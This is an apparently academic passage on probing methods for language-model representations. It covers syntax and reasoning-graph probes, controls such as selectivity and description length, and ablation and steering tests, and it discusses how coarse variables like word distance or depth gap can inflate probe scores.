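Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how accuracy changes with the distance between words. They trained structural and Polar Probes on 11,827 sentences, using the same three models and layer as the original Polar Probe study. They recorded whether each correct edge in the test sentences appeared in the minimum spanning tree, then grouped the edges by the distance between the words, the depth of the head, and how predictable each word was to the model.

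Accuracy fell with distance and depth but hardly changed with predictability. For heads at depth 10, the probe did no better than the raw-activation baseline, which builds the tree from distances between the model's original vectors without fitting a map.

In natural text, long edges differ from short ones in many ways, so Diego-Simón and colleagues also generated 80,000 controlled sentences. Some had adverbs between the subject and the verb, as in "The cat quickly and silently walks". The adverbs lengthen the edge without adding a noun that the probe could confuse with the subject. Even a distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

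Other sentences separated the effect of distance from that of depth. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the deepest subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are adjacent, while "mouse" and "moves" are far apart. The probes did better on the deeper pairs, but on the innermost pair they were no better than the raw activations, probably because the two words are adjacent. Depth also mattered, though less than distance. When the distance between subject and verb stayed the same, accuracy tended to fall with depth, with some recovery for the last pair.

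The probes also made errors in short sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are big", often connecting the verb to the nearer noun, "cabinet", as well as to the subject. These errors were more common when the nouns were both singular or both plural. Nearness alone can't explain this difference, because the words are equally far apart whether or not the nouns match.

Lower accuracy on long edges does not prove that a probe relies on nearness. The model may represent long-distance relations less clearly, or store them nonlinearly. The training data may also contribute, because most of its edges are short. A probe that relied only on nearness would find every edge between neighboring words and none of the others. The actual probes fell between this pattern and perfect accuracy. Overall, they did far better than the raw activations and a baseline based on word positions.

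### Which relations the average hides

In *Representation of syntax in LLMs*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) fitted 64-dimensional structural probes to BERT-base and four other models, using the Penn Treebank. They calculated a separate attachment score for each of 42 grammatical relations. The probes were trained without relation labels, so each score measures how often the probe finds edges of that type, not whether it can label the relation.

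Auxiliaries in passive sentences and fixed expressions such as "as well as" were among the easiest relations for the probe to recover. Links between clauses were among the hardest, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". The probe recovered passive auxiliaries far more reliably than adverbial clauses like this one, although the development data contain similar numbers of each (286 and 293), so frequency does not explain the difference.

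Failures on rare relations barely change UUAS because it weights each relation by its number of edges. Four common relations make up 42% of the edges in the development data: prepositions, their objects, determiners and nouns that modify other nouns. Adverbial clauses make up only 0.9%, so a probe that missed all of them would lose less than one point of UUAS.

Vigneaux and colleagues then used three properties of each relation to predict its score: the average logarithm of the distance between the words, the spread of those logarithms, and the diversity of the heads. They measured diversity with a form of entropy that takes word similarity into account:

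H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of the relation's edges that have x as the head, and Z is the similarity in meaning between two words, from 0 to 1. If a relation has two equally common heads, H is 1 when their similarity is 0, 0.42 when it is 0.5, and 0 when it is 1.

The fitted equation for BERT-base was

score = 1.045 − 0.082 × head diversity − 0.252 × mean log distance + 0.163 × spread

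The regression accounted for 74% of the variance in scores between relations. Doubling every distance in a relation lowers its predicted score by 0.252 × ln 2, or about 17 percentage points. Increasing head diversity by 1 lowers it by about 8 points. Spread has a positive effect because, for a given average, a relation with more spread-out distances tends to have more short edges.

The effects had the same signs in all five models, although the effect of spread was uncertain in one. Replacing the similarity measure with one based on BERT's own vectors made little difference.

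Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of head diversity as a limit on how abstractly the models represent syntax. If a relation usually has similar heads, the probe may be able to recognize it from those words, without a representation that works for any head. But the probe also uses a single matrix for every relation, and that matrix may be harder to fit when the heads vary, so the regression can't separate a limit of the model from a limit of the probe.

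Distance also affects some relations more than others. Clausal complements, such as "he needs cookies" in "I think he needs cookies", cover the widest range of distances, but the probe found them about equally often at short and long range. An average over all relations would not show this exception.

The researchers repeated the analysis on a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words. Its best UUAS was 9.3%, compared with 81.5% for BERT-base, and distance had almost no effect on the scores. Knowing which words tend to occur in the same sentence is therefore not enough to recover syntax trees. Nearness could still be a cue, because training on shuffled sentences also removes the connection between word order and grammar. The probe on this model did much worse than the left-to-right chain, so it could not reliably identify neighboring words.

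### Reasoning graphs and depth gaps

In a reasoning graph, the coarse variable can be the difference in depth between two statements. For the ProofWriter problems on which they tested their adjacency probe, Zhong and colleagues published the number of connected and unconnected pairs at each depth gap:

| Depth gap | Connected | Not connected | Share connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,425 | 601 | 90.0% |
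| 2 | 518 | 4,298 | 10.8% |
| 3 | 365 | 3,210 | 10.2% |
| 4 | 202 | 2,140 | 8.6% |
| 5 | 88 | 1,057 | 7.7% |

These counts make it possible to calculate the score of a simple rule: predict a connection whenever the depths differ by one. The rule finds 5,425 connections, raises 601 false alarms and misses 518 + 365 + 202 + 88 = 1,173 connections. Its precision is 5,425/6,026 = 0.90 and its recall is 5,425/6,598 = 0.82. The F1 score is

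F1 = 2 × 5,425 / (2 × 5,425 + 601 + 1,173) = 0.86

Predicting that every pair in the table is connected would give an F1 of only 0.54. The table leaves out pairs at the same depth, but these don't affect the rule's F1. Depth is based on the longest path, so two statements at the same depth can't be connected, and the rule correctly predicts that they aren't.

The proof that Fiona is nice has seven connections, five of which join neighboring depths. The rule finds those five but misses the connections from "Fiona is green" to "Fiona is smart" and "Fiona is nice", which span two and four levels. Its F1 on this proof is still 0.83, even though the two missing connections are what distinguish the proof from a simple chain.

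The calculation uses the true depths, which a probe has to estimate from the representations. It shows that a high F1 is possible without information about individual connections, but not that the adjacency probe follows the rule. To follow it exactly, the probe would also need depth to be encoded along more than one direction. The probe computes a weighted sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries of two representations. If only one entry encoded depth, a negative weight on it would rank pairs with a gap of 1 above pairs with larger gaps, but pairs at the same depth would rank highest.

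The study's baselines don't show whether the probe recovered individual connections or only depth. Removing the facts and rules from the input lowered both the adjacency score and the depth score, which would be expected in either case.

Zhong and colleagues scored the adjacency probe separately for each depth gap, using average precision. Random predictions would score about the share of pairs that are connected, which is 0.90 for a gap of 1 and 0.08 for a gap of 5. To make the groups comparable, they rescaled each group's scores so that its worst layer was 0 and its best layer was 1. The rescaled scores suggest that connections across larger gaps become easiest to recover in later layers. But they don't show how well the probe recovers connections within each group, as the original scores would, because an increase from 0.08 to 0.10 looks the same after rescaling as one from 0.08 to 0.80.

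In a steering experiment, researchers changed the vectors of Qwen3-4B during generation to reduce the combined loss of the depth, distance and adjacency probes. On problems the model had originally answered incorrectly, correct answers rose from 47 to as many as 73 out of 363 attempts. Because the change targeted all three losses together, this improvement also could come from better information about depth, about individual connections, or both.

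### Testing for finer information

These cases suggest several tests that separate coarse from fine information. For each test, the table gives the result to expect from a probe that has only the coarse variable and a reason why a better result may still be misleading.

| Test | Result with only coarse information | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Correlate predictions with labels within each country | 0 | States or provinces can act as smaller groups |
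| Leave whole countries out of training | The same prediction throughout a missing country | Neighboring countries share features |
| Score syntax edges by distance in the text | 100% for neighboring words, 0% for others | Familiar word pairs can reveal some longer edges |
| Score connections within each depth gap | No better than chance | Connected statements may share more words |

Leaving out larger groups makes the second test stricter. Barenholtz left out each of five continents in turn, which prevents the probe from placing a missing country by its similarity to neighbors on the same continent. Barenholtz did the same for historical figures with five long blocks of death years. The earliest and latest blocks are the most demanding because their dates fall outside the range of the probe's training labels.

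In all three domains, the probe can be compared with a predictor based on the coarse variable, but the result depends on which predictor is used. Country means and the depth-gap rule both receive the true value of the coarse variable, so a probe that scores below them may still capture fine information but make more errors about the country or the depth. A fairer comparison estimates the coarse variable from the same representations. For reasoning graphs, a researcher could predict each statement's depth with a depth probe, use separate data to choose which range of predicted gaps counts as a connection, and compare the F1 score with the adjacency probe's at the same layer.

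A researcher can also change the training objective so that coarse information no longer lowers the loss. For latitude, the probe can be fit to deviations from each country's mean, or trained with a ranking loss only on pairs from the same country. For reasoning graphs, a ranking loss could compare each connected pair with an unconnected pair that has the same depth gap. The depth-gap rule gives both pairs the same score, so its loss can't fall below 0.69 per comparison. Any reliable improvement on new problems must come from other information.

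## What a probe's score does and does not show

A good score supports a claim about a model only if the probe could not have scored as well without the structure in question. The table lists what a researcher can conclude with each loss, assuming they test the probe on new data and compare it with a suitable baseline.

| Loss | A good score supports | It does not show | After a poor score, the model may still |
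|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | A weighted sum approximates the values | Accurate differences between similar items | Encode the order in uneven steps, or the values along a curve |
| Ranking | One direction puts items in roughly the right order | Equal steps between levels | Encode the values on a circle or as waves |
| Classification | A flat boundary separates the classes | That the weights are the model's own direction for the class | Separate the classes with a curved boundary |
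| Pairwise distance | One linear map gives roughly the right layout | A root, or meaning in single axes | Distinguish connected from unconnected items |
| Tree | One linear map makes the correct tree shortest | Graded distances between unconnected items | Encode the tree nonlinearly |
| Distance and direction | Relations of one type point roughly the same way | Exact distances | Record each relation in one word's own vector |

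A poor score shows only that this probe, trained with this loss on this amount of data, did not find the structure. In the comparison of tree and distance losses, changing only the loss raised UUAS in English by 11.1 points. When Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, cut their training set from 39,832 sentences to as few as 400, accuracy at finding each word's head fell considerably, although the representations were the same.

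A poor score on one layer is more informative if the same probe, with the same data, succeeds on another. The difference must then come from the representations, but the structure may still be present in the first layer in a form that is harder for a linear map to recover.

### Shuffled labels and random weights

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels, refit the probe and test it again. If it still scores well, the experiment has a flaw, such as the same items appearing in both training and test data. The control also shows what score to expect by chance. When Zhong and colleagues shuffled the labels of their reasoning graphs, the probe's adjacency F1 fell close to that of random predictions.

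But shuffling the labels gives little indication of how much a probe's score depends on the probe rather than the representation. Shuffled labels contain no pattern that carries over to new items, so even a very flexible probe fails on them.

A second comparison replaces the model with one of the same design whose weights are random. This measures how much of the score comes from the input and the architecture. A probe on ELMo's random counterpart reached a UUAS of 59.8%, while the Polar Probe scored close to zero on a random Llama 3. A large gap between the trained and random models' scores shows that training the model made the target easier to recover, but not whether the model learned the target itself or something coarser that predicts it.

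### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much a probe could achieve by memorizing words. They created control tasks, which assign each distinct word a random label that stays the same in every context. In the part-of-speech version, "cat" might always be labeled an adverb and "ran" a determiner. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help predict these labels, but a probe that recognizes each word can learn them and apply them to new sentences. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

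The table gives their results for the first contextual layer of ELMo, in percent. The nonlinear probes have one hidden layer.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes label parts of speech about equally well, but the large nonlinear probe is also very good at memorizing arbitrary labels. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting, did not reliably improve selectivity.

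Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from easier access to word identity.

For dependency edges, their control assigns each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. These attachments don't form a tree, so there are no tree distances to train a structural probe on. The random trees that Limisiewicz and Mareček used to test memorization are a closer equivalent for probes trained with a distance loss.

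Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control tasks differ from the real task in more than the randomness of their labels. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, while a control task gives it the same label every time. The best model for a control task therefore memorizes a label for each word and guesses the most frequent label for unfamiliar words.

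Selectivity also assumes that success on the control task comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. It tested a method that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. By this measure it was the least selective method in the study, although the study's other evidence suggested the opposite. One explanation is that representations identify words, so any method that extracts information from them well can learn a label for each word.

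High selectivity makes memorization of individual words an unlikely explanation for a probe's score, but the probe may still rely on a simpler property that many words share. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the target property, which is too strong a conclusion when the target is structured.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. With a probe that gives label yᵢ the probability p(yᵢ | hᵢ), the labels cost

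−Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

which is the probe's cross-entropy in bits. Bob also needs the probe, so the full description length includes its cost.

Voita and Titov calculate description length in two ways. A variational code explicitly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and this number rises with the precision the weights require. An online code sends the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first block without a probe, the sender and receiver both train the same probe on it, and the sender uses that probe to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process for the remaining blocks.

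Suppose we encode 1,000 labels from two equally common classes. The first 100 take one bit each. If a probe trained on those 100 gives every remaining label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 take 0.152 bits each, for a total of 237 bits. If the labels follow no pattern that the probe can learn, the total stays close to 1,000 bits.

The table shows their results on Hewitt and Liang's task and data, using a nonlinear probe with two hidden layers. The first figure in each pair is for parts of speech and the second for the control task.

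| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1, accuracy on the real labels and accuracy on the control labels differ by less than 6 points, but the control labels take more than five times as many bits to encode. Layer 0 gives each word the same vector in every context, which suits the control task, so the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones. The real labels still have the shorter code because the probe learns them from fewer examples. Code lengths were also stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy was not, so researchers have less need to search for a selective probe.

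### Invented words

Both syntax probes scored lower on Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's sentences with invented words. Their remaining performance can't come from recognizing the replaced words, but it can come from word order or from the real words left in the sentence. The scores may have dropped because the probes relied on word meaning or because the model processes such unusual sentences less well.

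### Why coarse information passes these controls

The probe that predicts latitude only from a place's country scores high, and none of the general controls reveals the problem.

| Control | What it can rule out | Result when the probe has only the country |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Flaws such as overlapping training and test data | The score falls to zero, as it should |
| Random weights | Success due to input and architecture alone | The score falls, because the model learned the countries in training |
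| Control task | Memorizing a label for each name | The control score is low, because places in one country look the same |
| Description length | Patterns that take a large probe or much data to learn | The code is short, because a few country averages are easy to learn |

A syntax probe can be tested on sentences in which invented words replace real ones. The replacement keeps the word order, so a probe that links neighboring words would still pass. This test has no direct equivalent for place names.

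Description length can even favor coarse information. The reasoning graphs of Zhong and colleagues contain 17,904 pairs of statements with different depths, of which 6,598 are connected. Encoding whether each pair is connected takes about 17,000 bits if Bob knows only the overall share of connected pairs. If he also knows each pair's depth gap and the share of connected pairs at each of the five gaps, it takes about 8,300 bits, even though he still has no information about which pairs at a given gap are connected.

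A control can detect a probe's reliance on a coarse variable if the researcher designs the control around that variable. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position. Its probes predict whether patching a state from a chain of thought into the model recovers the correct answer. Patching succeeds more often with states from early positions, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone.

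The study uses two controls. One gives all states at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can identify positions. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but removes any link between the label and the individual state. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so position alone does not explain their scores. The average gain in AUC was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

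The equivalent for latitude is to shuffle the labels within each country. A probe that recovers only the country would then score an R² of 0.94 on both the real and shuffled labels. A probe that also recovered half the variance within countries would score 0.97 on the real labels, a gain of only 0.03. The comparison is therefore easier to interpret if the researcher also reports scores within each country.

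### Simple or powerful probes

Hewitt and Liang prefer selective probes, which usually means simple ones. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the best-performing probe, however complex. Their reasoning starts from mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing a representation h reduces uncertainty about a label Y. For any probe,

H(Y) − cross-entropy ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; sentence)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label without the representation. Suppose the label has two equally common values, so H(Y) is 1 bit. A linear probe with a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits shows that the representation contains at least 0.6 bits about the label. If a nonlinear probe reaches 0.1 bits, the representation contains at least 0.9. The better probe gives the more accurate estimate, so restricting probes to simple ones only makes the estimate worse.

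The right-hand inequality holds because the model computes its representations from the sentence, and computation can't add information about the label. So if we use mutual information to measure what a model has learned about syntax, the plain text always scores at least as high as BERT's vectors, and no layer scores higher than any earlier layer. Mutual information therefore can't explain why syntax is easiest to recover from the middle layers.

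Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, provide a measure that can. They fix a family V of allowed predictors, such as linear probes, and define

usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

Here H_V(Y | h) is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in V achieves with the representation h, and H_V(Y) is the lowest that any predictor in V achieves without it.

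For example, a representation might have two entries, each 0 or 1, with a label that is 1 when they differ. If all four combinations are equally common, the mutual information between the representation and the label is 1 bit, because the representation determines the label. But no linear probe can do better than giving both labels a probability of 0.5, so the linearly usable information is 0. If the next layer computes a third entry that equals the label, the linearly usable information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays the same. A restricted family of probes can therefore measure how far the model has computed the answer in a form that such probes can read.

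### Neither argument settles the choice of loss

Which probe performs best depends on the score used, so the advice to use the best-performing probe does not settle which loss to prefer. The tree loss did better on UUAS in most of the nine languages, but the distance loss did better on DSpr.

Mutual information does not help either, because it stays the same under any one-to-one relabeling. Since a tree and its table of distances determine each other, a representation contains the same number of bits about each. Replacing depths 0, 1, 2 and 3 with 7, 2, 9 and 4 also leaves mutual information unchanged. It does not depend on order or distance, the properties that distinguish a ranking or distance loss from a classification loss.

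Usable information depends on the form of the probe, but it always measures performance by cross-entropy. A distance probe outputs distances, so the researcher has to choose a rule that turns them into probabilities. One rule centers a Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides of its peak, on each predicted distance, so that cross-entropy rises with the absolute error. Another, the tree likelihood, turns the same distances into a probability for each tree.

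The two rules can yield different amounts of usable information for the same representation. Suppose the best available map gives the ten-word chain its near-and-far layout, with squared distances of only 1 and 2. Scaling up this layout brings the probability of the correct tree as close to 1 as desired, so all the information about the tree is usable under the tree likelihood. Under the Laplace rule, the longer distances remain uncertain. A researcher who measures usable information therefore still has to make a choice, but of a predictive family instead of a loss.

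### Choosing the metric before the probe

Hall Maudslay and colleagues propose a different order of work, in which researchers first choose the metric that best captures the structure they believe a representation has, and then build a lightweight probe for it. Anyone who proposes a new metric should explain why it is worthwhile. They should also study what the metric is sensitive to separately from any claim about a particular model, so that readers can tell a finding about BERT from a finding about the metric.

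The strongest reason to choose the metric first is that researchers can otherwise reach almost any conclusion through their choice of loss and metric. The nine-language results could support a claim that BERT contains more syntax than earlier work found, or less, depending on which score the researcher emphasizes. Choosing the metric first also determines the baseline. A syntax probe scored by UUAS has to beat the left-to-right chain, and a probe for world coordinates scored by R² has to beat a predictor given the country.

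Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend UUAS over DSpr, partly because parsing researchers have long used it and understand it well. Familiarity is a weak reason on its own, since the right metric depends on the claim. UUAS suits claims about which words are connected, distance error suits claims about a tree-shaped layout, and claims about fine detail require a score computed within coarse groups. The natural choice of training loss is then one that penalizes the same errors as the metric.

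Researchers also need to make other choices, such as which layer to report, before testing. In their study of tree traversal, Dawes and colleagues report the layer with the lowest test error for each model, and acknowledge that this can make the results look too good. Selecting the layer on separate data would avoid this.

### Removing a subspace

A probe can recover information that the model never uses. Researchers can run causal tests of whether the model uses it by changing the representation and measuring the effect on the model's output.

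Dawes and colleagues removed the directions found by their distance and depth probes, then had the model generate its answer again. The ablation replaces each vector x at one layer with x − Px, where P projects onto the subspace spanned by these directions. On the tree problems, removing six dimensions from layer 31 of the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model reduced accuracy about as much as removing the six main directions of variation in its chain of thought.

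The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on only the GSM8K problems that the model had originally answered correctly.

| Removed subspace | Reasoning model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.75 | 6.23 |
| Depth probe | 3.02 | 18.36 |
| Distance probe | 5.49 | 33.77 |
| Both probes | 4.40 | 39.02 |

In the reasoning model, the percentages correspond to 20 lost answers out of 364 for the distance probe and 10 for the random subspace. Removing both probes' directions lost fewer answers than removing the distance directions alone, so a difference of this size may not be reliable. The effect is much larger in the chat model, which Dawes and colleagues attribute to a more fragile computation rather than a better representation of hierarchy.

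A random subspace is also an easy baseline to beat. The probes work within the ten main directions of variation, which contain about 90% of the variance in most layers on the tree task, while a few random directions out of thousands contain very little of it. A stricter test would remove random subspaces from within the same ten directions.

On HiBench questions about the common ancestor of two nodes, the model originally answered 33 of 82 correctly. With the probe's subspace removed, it still answered 17 of those 33 correctly (51.52%), compared with 24 (72.73%) with a random subspace removed. But it also correctly answered 16 questions that it had previously missed, so its overall accuracy did not change. The GSM8K figures could hide similar gains, because they leave out the problems that the model originally got wrong.

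A probe's predictions can also improve without a matching increase in how much its subspace affects the model's outputs. When Dawes and colleagues gave the probes 50 directions instead of 10, the probes' correlations improved substantially, but removing the resulting subspace had a much smaller effect on the model's outputs.

### Steering with a probe

Steering changes a representation in a chosen direction instead of deleting part of it. Zhong and colleagues let Qwen3-4B write the first 384 tokens of a solution, then steered it by adjusting its vectors at the statements that belong to the correct proof. They took a single gradient step on the combined probe loss, limited to 0.1% of the size of the selected vectors.

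They tried this three times on each of 121 problems that the model had originally answered incorrectly. With this one adjustment, correct answers rose from 47 to 63 out of 363, with an improvement in all three rounds. On 121 problems that the model had originally answered correctly, the total hardly changed, at 332 without steering and 331 with it.

The comparison was with no steering, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the graph structure. The method uses the correct proof to decide both which statements to change and how to change them. Making those statements more prominent might help even if the relations between them were wrong. Two further conditions would test this: random changes of the same size at the same statements, and gradient steps toward a graph with shuffled connections.

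Diego-Simón and colleagues used the Polar Probe's prototypes to steer Llama 3 8B. They converted the prototype pᵣ for a relation into a direction in the model's own space, v = B⁺pᵣ, where B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the probe's matrix. They asked the model questions such as "Which variable is immediately greater than y?" and added or subtracted a multiple of v at the correct entity. In the middle layers, adding it made the correct answer more probable and subtracting it made the answer less probable.

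Since the two changes have the same size, a general disturbance can't explain their opposite effects. But the researchers didn't test random directions for comparison, and they changed only the correct entity. The prototype might make an entity a more likely answer to any question. A more specific test would be to move a wrong entity along the prototype and check whether it becomes the answer only to questions about that relation.

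Diego-Simón and colleagues also compared the probe's errors with the model's answers. Larger errors in relation type were associated with a lower score for the correct answer, but errors in distance showed no such relationship.

### What a causal effect leaves open about geometry

An ablation tests whether a subspace matters, but not how points are arranged within it. The projection for a probe B with independent rows is

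P = Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹B

Replacing B with MB, where M is any invertible matrix, leaves P unchanged but can distort the distances almost arbitrarily. If a two-dimensional probe maps the difference between two words to (1, 1), their squared distance is 2. Stretching the second axis by a factor of 10 makes it 101. The ablation deletes the same information in both cases, so its effect can't show which distances are accurate.

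Removing directions that encode only coarse information can also damage a model's performance. For example, deleting the directions that encode countries would damage a model's answers about latitude even if the model had no finer map. Likewise, removing a subspace that only distinguishes connected words from unconnected ones could disrupt the model's grammar, but this would not show that the model uses graded tree distances.

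Testing the fine geometry requires a change that leaves the coarse information intact. For example, a researcher could move a node from two edges away to three, so that it is not directly connected in either case, and check whether the model's answer for the path length changes by one. Gupta and colleagues ran this kind of test on the weekday circle and found that partial moves toward a neighboring day had almost no effect, although swapping whole days had changed models' answers in earlier experiments.
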